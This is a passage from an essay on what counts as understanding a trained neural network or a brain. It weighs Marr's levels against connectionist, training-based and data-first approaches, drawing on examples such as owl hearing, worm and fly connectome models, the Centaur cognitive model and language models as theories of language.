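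Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the "straightforward explanation" of a trained network, a complete trace of the calculations that lead from one input to one output. Such a trace is always available and matches the network perfectly. It even amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input, but it explains very little. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million weights and does roughly one multiplication with each of them for every fragment of text. Someone who read the trace at one multiplication per second would need about four years to get through a single fragment, and would then have checked one output without learning what the model would do with a slightly different sentence.

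The trace is perfectly faithful because it follows exactly the same steps as the network, so faithfulness can't be enough for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still make faithfulness the goal of mechanistic interpretability, but they also want explanations to be compact and to describe the network's activations as features. For them, a faithful explanation matches the activations at each layer as well as the outputs.

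The trace also bears on how complete an account of a mechanism should be. Mechanists typically demand *completeness*, meaning that an explanation should include every causally relevant part. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) notes that descriptions of neural networks normally leave out the hardware that does the arithmetic, so they count only as "mechanism sketches". This omission seems harmless, because adding transistor voltages to a four-year trace wouldn't make it clearer.

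Other gaps do more damage. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) warns that incomplete mechanisms can give a false sense of understanding. Many neuroscientists show that part of the brain affects an ability and call this a mechanism, without describing how that part helps produce the ability. A researcher who ablates part of a language model and finds that its grammar gets worse has the same kind of result. To find out what is missing, she needs some idea of what the part might contribute, so she has to think about the problem of producing grammatical sentences.

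### Abilities that may have no neat theory

Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, have doubted whether such problem-level ideas always exist. In an early dispute about memory, *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) described a memory system made of many units that excite and inhibit one another through adjustable connections. No single unit stores a memory. Each experience slightly changes many connections, and remembering it means recreating a pattern of activity across the units.

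Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, conceded that memory is probably distributed like this. But he considered it a fact about physiology, which psychologists could ignore because their theories belong at Marr's computational level. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, replied that he had left out the algorithmic level, where most psychology is done. Psychologists measure how long people take, which problems they find hard and how their performance declines in bad conditions. None of this follows from a statement of what people compute. For example, two sorting programs can return the same list even if one makes about 500,000 comparisons to sort a thousand names and the other makes fewer than 10,000.

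Other colleagues compared the network to assembly language, the detailed instructions for a particular machine. They saw a psychological theory as the same program in Pascal, which is shorter and easier to read, so they saw little reason to study the assembly code. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the two are sure to match exactly only when a compiler has translated one into the other. If a programmer writes directly in assembly language, there may be no corresponding Pascal program. Nobody compiled the brain from a psychological theory. The argument fits trained networks even better, because we know that nobody wrote them in a higher-level language first.

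Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison with physics. Newton's mechanics is a very good approximation for everyday objects, and quantum theory explains when it will fail. Psychologists had proposed a similar approximation, that people have a detector for each word they know, which John Morton called a logogen. They then had to decide how many logogens a word has, such as whether its printed and spoken forms need separate ones. In a distributed network, the patterns for the printed and spoken word can partly overlap, so the network can have the equivalent of half a logogen.

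This position was still fairly modest in 1985. Rumelhart and McClelland did not object to starting from the problem as a strategy, and they admitted that models without distributed memories could fit some of the same data.

By 2010 the disagreement was sharper. Tom Griffiths and colleagues were explaining human reasoning by starting from the problem it has to solve, which they described as calculating probabilities over structures such as a family tree of species. Suppose someone learns that robins carry a certain gene and wonders whether sparrows and salmon carry it too. Sparrows are closer to robins on the tree than salmon are, so they are more likely to share the gene, and the rules of probability can be used to calculate how much more likely.

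In the same journal issue, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) called the elements of such theories "occasionally useful but often misleading" in *Letting structure emerge*. They held that thought and language emerge from many simple processes, none of which is itself a piece of thinking, and that nothing in those processes corresponds to the tree. Elsewhere, McClelland (2010) similarly found systems of symbols and rules useful as approximations, but thought they had trouble capturing how flexibly people's abilities vary with context.

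Bechtel and Shagrir report a good reply from supporters of the probabilistic approach. If you had a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols on its keys, you would be much more likely to work out its procedure if you first realised that it was adding. Bechtel and Shagrir agree, but ask how you would realise that. For eye movements, the relation between velocity and position shows what the system is computing. It is harder to think of a fact about the world that would show what a system computes when it holds a conversation.

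In Marr's scheme, an ability that emerges from many interactions and has no simpler description is Type 2. French and Thomas (2015), in *Interactive effects of explicit emergent structure*, complain that emergence is largely missing from his three levels, at least for Type 1 systems. Bechtel and Shagrir respond that the levels separate different questions about a system, so they were never meant to cover how large things emerge from small ones. Marr and the connectionists differed mostly about how often to expect Type 2 abilities. Marr advised people to look for problems that had Type 1 theories, whereas the connectionists thought that much of the mind would turn out to be Type 2.

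Marr's Type 2 example was protein folding. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without following the interactions along the chain. Cao and Yamins point out that nobody claims the layers of such networks correspond to the machinery that builds a protein or the energies that make it fold. By the mechanists' standard, then, these networks are not models of how proteins fold.

Yet part of AlphaFold's success has a short explanation. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one tends to go with a mutation in the other. For years before AlphaFold, biologists used this link to find clues to a protein's shape by comparing related proteins from many species. AlphaFold takes such comparisons as part of its input, and its accuracy depends heavily on them. The link is a problem-level fact, but the problem is how to infer a shape from the records of evolution, which is quite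 different from how a chain of amino acids folds. So a network that predicts the results of a Type 2 process in nature need not be entirely Type 2 itself.

Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that a connectionist network which performs a task is not yet a theory of how people perform it. Suppose a network learns to read English words aloud and makes mistakes like a person's. If its builders can't say which aspects of the trained network matter for reading, they have two systems they can't explain, the network and the human reader. Smolensky had described how this happens in *Proper treatment of connectionism*. The units in the middle of a network represent neither its inputs nor its outputs, so nobody specifies their values, and what they compute depends on the learning procedure.

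Goldsmith (1998) asked whether psychologists should respond by switching to more transparent networks, in which each unit stands for one thing. That may help in designing a new model, but not in explaining an existing one.

*Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) suggests another reply, which is that the modeller doesn't need a full solution in advance. Psychologists rarely start with a complete theory. A term like "executive function" leaves much unspecified, and theorists may learn something from a network that carries out the function in a way they didn't expect.

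McCloskey could accept most of this, because he thought networks could be useful in the way laboratory animals are, as simpler systems to experiment on. They would help people find a theory, but would not themselves be theories. The comparison suits mechanistic interpretability well, except that its researchers usually want to understand the network for its own sake. They don't have to show that a language model works like a person, but they still need a theory of the model.

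### Tic-tac-toe, Go and the length of a description

If a trained network isn't a theory of anything, perhaps the program that trained it is the best explanation available. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a network that learns to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand in an ordinary university course. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog. They conclude that people understand such networks best through the objective, the architecture and the learning rule, and they advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

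Lillicrap and Kording's main reason was that a trained network may have no short description. They compared tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules can't be beaten. People have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, without much success. Lillicrap and Kording think that unbeatable Go would take so many rules that nobody can know the number. No matter how many of the most important rules a player learned, the rest would still contain a lot of information about how to improve.

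They attribute this partly to the number of possible games. If a game of Go has 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each, there are 10^1600 possible games, and ruling out half of them still leaves about 10^1599.7. But good advice usually applies at every move, and a rule that halved the choices each time would divide the number of games by about 10^241.

An enormous game can also have a short theory. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With enough heaps there are more possible games than in Go, yet Charles Bouton published a complete strategy in 1901. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and always leaves an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the right move is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 001, 100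 and 101. Someone who didn't know this rule might look at a network trained on Nim and decide that the game was as complicated as Go. The real evidence that Go has no short theory is that people have looked hard for one and not found it, which is suggestive but doesn't prove that there isn't one.

Lillicrap and Kording's better argument starts from what people know about the world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, are often held by clowns, and are red in a famous song. No principle implies these facts. People know about roughly 30,000 categories of object, and they seem to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Any system that matches people on the same tasks has to contain something like this information. Networks of the time trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, still needed about 100,000 adjustable numbers after compression,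 and people couldn't read the compressed versions either.

Even when a list of facts is too long to summarise, the way to look them up can be easy to explain, as it is for a telephone directory in alphabetical order. A language model might likewise store a million facts that no theory predicts and retrieve most of them in a few ways that people could describe. Researchers have to examine models to find out whether they are this orderly. Lillicrap and Kording's argument implies that no short description can replace the network, but most researchers want less than a replacement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on the explanation's purpose.

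Ayonrinde and Jaburi are also more hopeful. The weaker form of their principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of a network that has learned to generalise, if someone finds the right explanation. They offer this as a conjecture without arguing that it is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability will fail if it is false.

Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, but they say programmers should be able to use it to write a powerful image-recognition network directly, without training it. Marr had set much the same test for physiologists who found neurons that respond to hands. This is a very demanding test of understanding, since a doctor can understand a good deal about a kidney without being able to make one.

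The recipe for training leaves out most of what people want to know about a particular network. The same code can produce a network that recognises dogs or one that looks for tumours in X-rays, depending on the training images. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that most of the information comes from the data, and that nobody can convey it in a form another person would understand. So someone who understands only the recipe would have to test a given network to find out whether it mistakes a husky for a wolf.

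### A mechanics of learning

The training recipe may also be poorly understood, since even short code can have effects that people can't foresee. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, admit that engineers still discover training methods largely by trial and error. They argue that a mathematical theory of training is now emerging, which they propose to call learning mechanics.

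They also tell the story of flight differently from Marr. In their version, aeroplanes that people built by trial and error helped motivate aerodynamic theory, and they hope trained networks will prompt a theory of learning in the same way.

The name comes from a comparison with physics. Mechanics explains how forces move objects through space. In training, the thing that moves is the whole list of weights, θ, and the simplest learning rule moves it like this:

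θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η·∇L(θ_t)

L is the penalty that training is meant to reduce, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with one weight and the penalty L = θ², whose slope is 2θ. If the weight starts at 3 and η is 0.1, it moves to 2.4, then 1.92, and so on towards zero. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 2η, so we can tell without running the program that training will settle down for any positive η below 1, and that above 1 the weight will swing back and forth by growing amounts.

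Real training follows equally explicit equations, and researchers can measure every quantity in them. Simon and colleagues therefore say that training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because any of it is hidden. They propose studying simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, and looking for regularities in averages, as physicists do with gases.

The best-known regularities are scaling laws. As developers make a language model larger, its average penalty falls along a smooth curve, which often looks like

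L(N) = L₀ + c·N^(−α),

where N is the number of weights and L₀, c and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. If α is 0.1, a model with ten times as many weights has about a fifth less penalty above the floor L₀. Simon and colleagues list such laws alongside Kepler's. Like Kepler's, they summarise observations very well without explaining them, and no theory can yet reliably predict α for realistic networks before anyone trains them.

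Lillicrap and Kording had rejected the comparison with gases. A gas has useful averages such as temperature because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past, whereas every brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. But they wanted a short description that could perform the brain's tasks, such as recognising objects. Simon and colleagues want much less from their averages. A scaling law predicts a model's overall performance and doesn't need to predict which questions the model will get wrong.

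For the same reason, learning mechanics can't replace the study of particular networks. Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability is its biology. Theorists would work out when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as that features correspond to directions and that only a few features matter for any one input. They would also explain how circuits form during training, much as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do. Interpretability researchers would find phenomena for the theorists to explain, as they already have in small networks that learn modular addition.

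In a footnote, Simon and colleagues compare their physics, biology and psychology to Marr's implementation, algorithmic and computational levels. The fit is poor because Marr's levels all describe a finished system, and none covers how it came about. His top level also includes explaining why a computation is the right one for the problem, which a survey of a model's capabilities and goals wouldn't do.

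Simon and colleagues review evidence that very different networks often end up with similar internal representations. In one experiment, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. If different networks reach the same solution, the most likely cause is something in the problem they share, and Simon and colleagues suggest that it is structure in the data. Marr similarly explained the matching rules of stereo vision by facts about surfaces. But the evidence is unsettled, because recent work has found that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

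Some critics say that the field needs a theory of data rather than of learning. Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems. They expect theorists to solve these problems within a decade. Nobody can yet state the structure of ordinary photographs or text the way Marr and Poggio could state that surfaces are mostly smooth.

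## What each approach has achieved with brains and models of minds

Problem-first research has done best with problems that have a short, exact statement. One of them is finding the direction of a sound. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. If the ears are a distance d apart, sound travels at speed c, and the source is at an angle θ from straight ahead, then

delay ≈ d·sin θ / c.

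If an animal's ears are 20 centimetres apart, a sound from directly to one side reaches the nearer ear about 0.58 milliseconds before the other. If the sound comes from 30 degrees off straight ahead, the delay is about 0.29 milliseconds. An animal that can measure the delay can therefore work out the sound's direction, but not whether the source is in front or behind.

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how nerve cells could measure the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears. Signals from the two ears enter a row of cells from opposite ends, and each cell fires strongly only when both signals reach it together. If the left ear hears the sound first, its signal gets further along the row before the two meet, so the position of the most active cell gives the sound's direction. Nobody had seen such a circuit at the time, but forty years later Catherine Carr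 and Masakazu Konishi described one in the brainstem of the barn owl. *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (Pillow, 2024) nevertheless counts this as a noteworthy success for starting with the problem the brain has to solve.

Small mammals are different. In 2001 David McAlpine and colleagues reported that many cells in guinea pigs respond best to delays longer than the animal's head can produce, which makes no sense in Jeffress's scheme. The animals seem to compare the overall activity of two large groups of cells instead. Nicol Harper and McAlpine then asked which arrangement would measure natural delays most accurately. They found that two groups work best for small heads and low-pitched sounds, and an evenly spread row works best for large heads or high-pitched sounds. The owl, which locates prey by high-pitched sounds, has the row. Recordings first showed that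 the two animals differ, and an analysis of the problem later explained why.

### What happened to Marr's theory of vision

Marr's own theory dealt with a much harder problem, vision. He took the purpose of vision to be knowing what is where by looking, and proposed that the brain does this in stages.

In Marr's theory, the brain begins by finding edges. Suppose the brightness along a row of an image, after some blurring, is 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. The steps between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and the changes in those steps are 2, 4, −4, −2. The sign flips where the brightness is rising fastest, at a point Marr called a zero-crossing. Next, the brain combines edges with cues such as stereo and motion into what he called the 2½-D sketch, which records the distance and slant of each visible surface relative to the viewer. Finally, it turns the sketch into a description of each object's solid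 shape. Marr and Keith Nishihara suggested building these descriptions from parts rather like cylinders. A person is one large cylinder that divides into a head, a trunk and limbs, and an arm divides into an upper arm and a forearm. Since the description follows the object's own axes, it should be much the same from any viewpoint, and the brain can look it up in a store of known shapes.

In *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, Edelman (2012) objects more to the purpose Marr gave vision than to his algorithms. People asked to mark out the objects in ordinary photographs produce as many descriptions as there are viewers, which counts against Marr's assumption that a scene contains a definite set of objects whatever the viewer's interests. Edelman also disputes Marr's assumption that a solid model of the scene would be useful. He argues that a complete list of surfaces, with their positions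 and angles, would be as hard to interpret as the original image, and that even a list of every named object wouldn't help someone find "something to swat a fly with". He thinks vision picks out what the viewer can do with things, largely by comparing what is in view with what the viewer has seen before.

Edelman had experimental evidence for his view. In 1992 Heinrich Bülthoff and Edelman taught people to recognise bent-wire shapes from a few angles, and people made more mistakes when the test angle was further from the ones they had learned. If the brain stored descriptions that didn't depend on viewpoint, the angle should have mattered little. Irving Biederman, who had developed a part-based theory similar to Marr's, answered that bent wires lack distinctive parts, and that people recognise objects with clear parts almost as well from new angles as from familiar ones. Edelman concludes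 that the part-based theory did badly both as an account of human vision and as a method for machine vision.

In 2012 a trained network called AlexNet showed that a machine could sort photographs well without a stage designed to recover surfaces or cylinders. In a contest with a thousand categories and five guesses allowed per photograph, it failed on 15.3% of the photographs, while the next best entry failed on 26.2%. A few months earlier, Marr's old collaborator Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, had dismissed such networks as probably "just a distraction". He gave Marr's reason, that the people who built networks hadn't said what the networks should compute, or why.

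In the same paper, though, Poggio observed that someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without knowing what algorithm it uses. He proposed adding learning and evolution to Marr's scheme, as levels above the computational one. Nishihara objected, rightly, it seems, that learning has its own mathematics, algorithms and mechanisms, so it is better treated as another thing to explain at each of Marr's levels.

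AlexNet owed its success partly to its design, as well as to learning. The network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, which makes sense given the problem, since a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Poggio estimated that changes of position, angle and size give a single object at least 10⁸ distinguishable images, whereas there are perhaps a thousand distinguishable kinds of dog. A system that can ignore those changes has therefore solved most of the recognition problem. But engineers got the design partly from neuroscience. Kunihiko Fukushima, whose stereo network Marr had criticised, based an early version on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats.

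### Two verdicts on the levels

After a debate in Cambridge, Máté Lengyel and Jonathan Pillow published opposing articles on Marr's levels in *The Journal of Physiology* in 2024. Lengyel argued that the levels are useful for neuroscience, and Pillow argued against them. *Blueprints of the Mind*, an essay on a University of Basel website, describes Lengyel's position as pluralistic and says it builds on Marr's insight and extends it to current computational neuroscience.

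Pillow revered Marr's levels as a student. He now thinks that Marr's advice to begin with the problem works for easy problems, such as locating sounds, but not for hard ones, such as recognising objects, where it is difficult even to say what the problem is. He calls zero-crossings and the 2½-D sketch dead ends of computer vision. He also lists discoveries that came from data and that nobody had predicted from the problem, including grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around, and replay, in which cells in the hippocampus repeat earlier patterns of activity.

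Pillow also argues that the levels may not separate cleanly in a brain, where the connections may themselves be the computation, and that they are a poor way to sort research. For example, people have placed recurrent neural networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, at the computational level, but Pillow thinks one could make a case for any of the three.

He argues more convincingly against the order in which Marr worked than against the questions Marr asked. If Edelman is right, Marr's theory failed because it gave a bad answer to the question of what vision is for, and Edelman exposed the mistake by asking that question again. Pillow wants neuroscientists to keep seeking computational understanding, and says only that it often makes sense to look carefully at the data first. Edelman similarly says that starting with a computational theory may suit someone who wants to know how vision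 could be done, but that someone who wants to know how a particular animal does it should let discoveries about its nerve cells change the theory.

### The worm's wiring

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* should be one of the easiest animals to understand from its parts, because it has only 302 nerve cells and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections, or connectome, in 1986. The map has helped them work out how the worm responds to touch and how it moves, but *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (Emmons, 2024) reports that the functions of many of the cells are still unknown.

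Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the connectome predicts the way cells respond to one another. In 113 worms, they used light to activate cells in the head one at a time and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. They then simulated the same experiment on the connectome, using standard assumptions about how cells behave. Cells with stronger predicted responses tended to respond more, but the overall match was very poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the simulation scored below 0. The match remained poor even when the team adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the recordings.

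Some of the missing signals bypass the wiring, because nerve cells can also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, responses matched the map somewhat better. It is also hard to predict whether one cell will excite or inhibit another. For example, one cell has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour through a common transmitter, but excites it instead by releasing a different chemical.

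Modellers have responded by combining wiring data with recordings. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) takes its connections from the connectome and its physiological parameters from measurements of living worms. It reproduces the worms' seemingly random switching between crawling forwards and backwards.

An expert can sometimes guess a circuit's purpose from its wiring alone. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted that six little-known cell types in the visual part of the fruit fly's brain detect the orientation of lines and edges. Such a prediction depends on knowing what an orientation detector looks like, which people learned from decades of work on other animals. Similarly, the weights of the made-up network for the Fourier transform made sense to a reader who already knew about waves.

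### A fly model built from wiring and a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined the two approaches. They built a network with one unit for every cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, 45,669 in all, and connected two units only where the connectome shows synapses, the contacts through which cells signal. Each unit's voltage V_i changes according to

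τ·dV_i/dt = −V_i + Σ_j α·σ·N·f(V_j) + V_rest + e_i

Here e_i is the light input, which only the eye's receptors get. N is the number of synapses from cell j to cell i, and σ is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit. The function f replaces negative voltages with zero. N comes from the connectome, and σ mostly from data on which transmitters each cell type uses. Nobody had measured the other parameters for every cell: how fast it reacts (τ), its resting voltage (V_rest) and the strength of a single synapse (α).

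The team assumed that cells of the same type share these values, which left 734 unknown numbers for a network with 1.5 million connections. A comparable network without the wiring data would have had about three million unknown numbers.

The team found the 734 numbers by training the network to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in clips from *Sintel*, an animated film. A small second network translated the cells' activity into arrows for the direction of motion. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The team trained 50 copies, which reached different solutions, and focused mainly on the ten that did the task best. The training used no recordings from flies.

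They then compared the model's cells with real ones from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's eye respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Biologists knew the preference of 32 types, and the typical prediction across the copies was right for all 32. The fly's first cells to respond to the direction of motion are called T4, for bright edges, and T5, for dark ones. The model got both right, and correctly predicted that the cells feeding into them don't respond to direction. They could also see how the model's T4 cells work. These cells receive quick excitation from one place and delayed inhibition from another, so an edge moving one way excites the cell before the inhibition arrives. Experiments on flies had found the same arrangement. One of the model's mistakes was to predict that a cell called Tm4 responds to brightening, when it responds to dimming.

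In one control, the team kept the wiring but gave the 734 numbers random values. The model still predicted which cells prefer brightening, but it did badly on direction. The preference for brightening or darkening seems to follow mostly from which synapses excite and which inhibit. In another control, the team trained the network using only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, and its predictions were poor. With the individual connections, the model could predict which cells are sensitive to direction, but it also needed the synapse counts to predict which direction each one prefers.

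Both the mechanism and the problem contributed here, but neither was enough alone. The researchers also had to know what the circuit was for. In *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling*, Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) trained similar networks on a variety of visual tasks. The networks learned many of them, but only tasks that involved detecting motion reliably produced cells with the right direction preferences. This suggests that researchers could test a guess about a circuit's purpose by training a network with the circuit's wiring for that purpose and checking whether its cells respond as the real ones do.

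### Later tests of the fly model

In some of the 50 copies, a type of T4 cell that prefers upward motion in real flies preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. Copies in which the cell preferred upward motion had an average error of 5.297 on the task, and those in which it preferred downward motion had 5.316, less than half a percent more. Lappalainen and colleagues suggested using task error to pick out the more realistic copies. But *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* reports that when researchers retrained the networks under nominally identical conditions, the group of copies with the lowest error didn't reliably match real flies, and tiny changes in performance could reorder the groups.

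The copies also differ in how they work. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) silenced the output of the T4 and T5 cells. This largely abolished the motion behaviour he was testing in 40 of the 50 copies, but the other ten must have been able to produce it without that output. He also tested the copies on a visual illusion, a stationary pattern of repeated brightness ramps that makes flies turn as if it were moving. He had predicted that at least 35 copies would signal motion in the same direction as the fly. Only three did for each version of the pattern, and none did for both. A model can therefore match many recordings and still not reproduce a fly's response to an illusion.

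Researchers commonly run a model with the real wiring and again with scrambled wiring, and conclude that the wiring's structure matters if the real version does better. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) points out that they have often adjusted the unmeasured settings until the real wiring worked, then used the same settings for the scrambled wiring, which puts it at a disadvantage. Liu repeated such comparisons more fairly by tuning the settings separately for each wiring and, where possible, allowing only settings that agree with independent measurements.

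Some conclusions held up. In a model of how flies learn about odours, keeping the signals for reward and punishment separate helped under every method. A model of the fly's sense of direction could keep a stable heading only with the real layout. Another conclusion reversed when the settings had to be realistic. When Liu tuned each version separately, the real wiring from the odour-learning cells to their outputs was more accurate than a scrambled version by 0.09, but when he also required realistic settings, it was less accurate by 0.09. With the mix of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all. Flies do learn about odours, so the fault must be in the model.

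### Networks that see like people, or don't

Worm and fly researchers at least know the animal's wiring, but psychologists who offer trained networks as models of the human mind can usually show only that the networks' behaviour or overall activity is similar to that of humans. This is much closer to what Marr called mimicry.

The best-known case is image-recognition networks, whose activity predicts the responses of cells in a monkey's visual cortex quite well. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that such predictions are weak evidence that networks and brains work alike, because two systems can agree on ordinary photographs while relying on different features. They wanted researchers to run experiments that separate those features, as psychologists do, and thought networks could explain almost none of the results psychologists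 already had.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2019. They made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a standard network chose it 22%. In another study, Bowers's group added a single pixel to each training picture, and the pixel's position indicated the category. Networks learned to rely on the pixel and did badly without it.

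Tal Golan and colleagues defended trained networks as a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. When a network fails a test, they argued, researchers should change its training or design and try again. The results on texture support them. Geirhos and colleagues retrained the same network on pictures with scrambled textures, and its preference for shape rose to 81%. In 2023 a Google team reported 87% for a much larger network. So the original preference for texture came largely from the training pictures, in which texture was usually enough to give the answer. This explains the preference by the problem the network had to solve, and the evidence comes from an experiment that Bowers would approve of.

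### Centaur

Centaur is a more ambitious model of the mind. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced it in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025). They collected 160 psychology experiments on topics such as gambling, memory and learning, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then added a small set of weights to Meta's language model Llama and trained those weights to predict each participant's next choice.

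The researchers tested Centaur on participants who weren't in its training data. It gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama without the extra training and about 57% for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models in almost every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, and on a kind of reasoning problem that was missing from its training.

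Bowers and colleagues replied in *Centaur: A Model without a Theory*. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat 256. When told to respond within a millisecond, which no person could do, it did. One would expect this of a model that has learned what people choose in certain experiments but not what limits them.

Other critics asked where the good predictions came from. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed the task descriptions and left only the record of earlier choices, and Centaur still predicted well on many of the tasks. It could hardly have been working through tasks it knew nothing about. People's choices are often repetitive, so a record of the last twenty makes the next one much easier to predict. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur produce whole sessions without a real person's choices to follow, its behaviour drifted away from people's.

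Binz and colleagues did use Centaur's predictions to develop a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not. In many of them, people had followed the best expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighs both considerations can be stated in one sentence and predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

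The researchers used Centaur's accuracy to estimate roughly how much of people's behaviour was predictable, and so which of the simple rule's errors were worth explaining. This is a reasonable use for a good mimic, but the understanding came from the revised rule. They demonstrated this approach on only one small task, while Centaur covers 160 experiments.

### Language models and human language

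In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald call language models "model systems" and proofs of concept for the view that people learn language from use and that its rules are matters of degree. They don't think the models replace linguistic theory.

Noam Chomsky had said that language models learn impossible languages, ones no human community could have, as easily as real ones, and so reveal nothing about language. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words. Others marked a verb by putting a special word exactly four words after it, which requires counting words, something no known language's rules do. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions.

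When *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 25 commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article in 2026, Philip Resnik assessed the article's claim at each of Marr's levels. He judged it clearly false at the implementation level, poorly motivated at the algorithmic level and problematic at the computational level. He considers language models good candidates for tools but thinks calling them models of cognition overstates the case.

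His point about implementation is easy to see, since nobody thinks the brain multiplies large tables of numbers on a chip. The procedures also differ in obvious ways. For example, a language model can look back at thousands of earlier words exactly as they were written, while people usually forget the exact wording of a sentence soon after understanding it.

The computational level matters most here, because a model might differ from people in every part and still show what problem people are solving. People read unexpected words more slowly, which suggests that they predict as they read. But in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger language models, which predict text better, were worse at predicting how long people spend on each word. If reading were the same problem as next-word prediction, and people were good at it, models that predict better should be more like people.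 The larger models seem to have learned more than readers know, especially about names and other rare words that still slow readers down.

Futrell and Mahowald can answer that a model system doesn't have to match what it models at every level. Biologists learn about human genes from flies, for example. A proof of concept needs no resemblance at all. If linguists say that nothing could learn grammar from examples without built-in rules, one machine that does so proves them wrong, but it doesn't show that children learn the same way. Large models train on trillions of words, whereas a child hears fewer than about 100 million by age thirteen. Researchers have since trained models on 100 million words or fewer, and these still learn a good deal of English grammar.

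## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Researchers who disagree about a model of a fly's brain can't look up how the brain really works. But they can test their methods on a system that is already understood. A method that recovers the known workings deserves some trust on other systems. If it fails on a simple system whose parts are all known, more data from brains probably won't fix it.

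Jonas and Kording (2017) ran the best-known test of this kind, before Kording and Lillicrap proposed explaining networks by their training. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* applied neuroscience's standard methods to a computer chip. It challenged the popular belief that the field mainly lacks data and that large enough recordings will reveal how the brain processes information.

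### Three video games on a simulated chip

The chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical one ran Atari's game console. A team of chip enthusiasts had stripped the packaging from several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the chip's work. Their simulation was accurate enough to run Atari games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of one animal, and simulated ten seconds of each. (The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so the games only started up.)

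Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. Those parts might add two numbers, or move a number between small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

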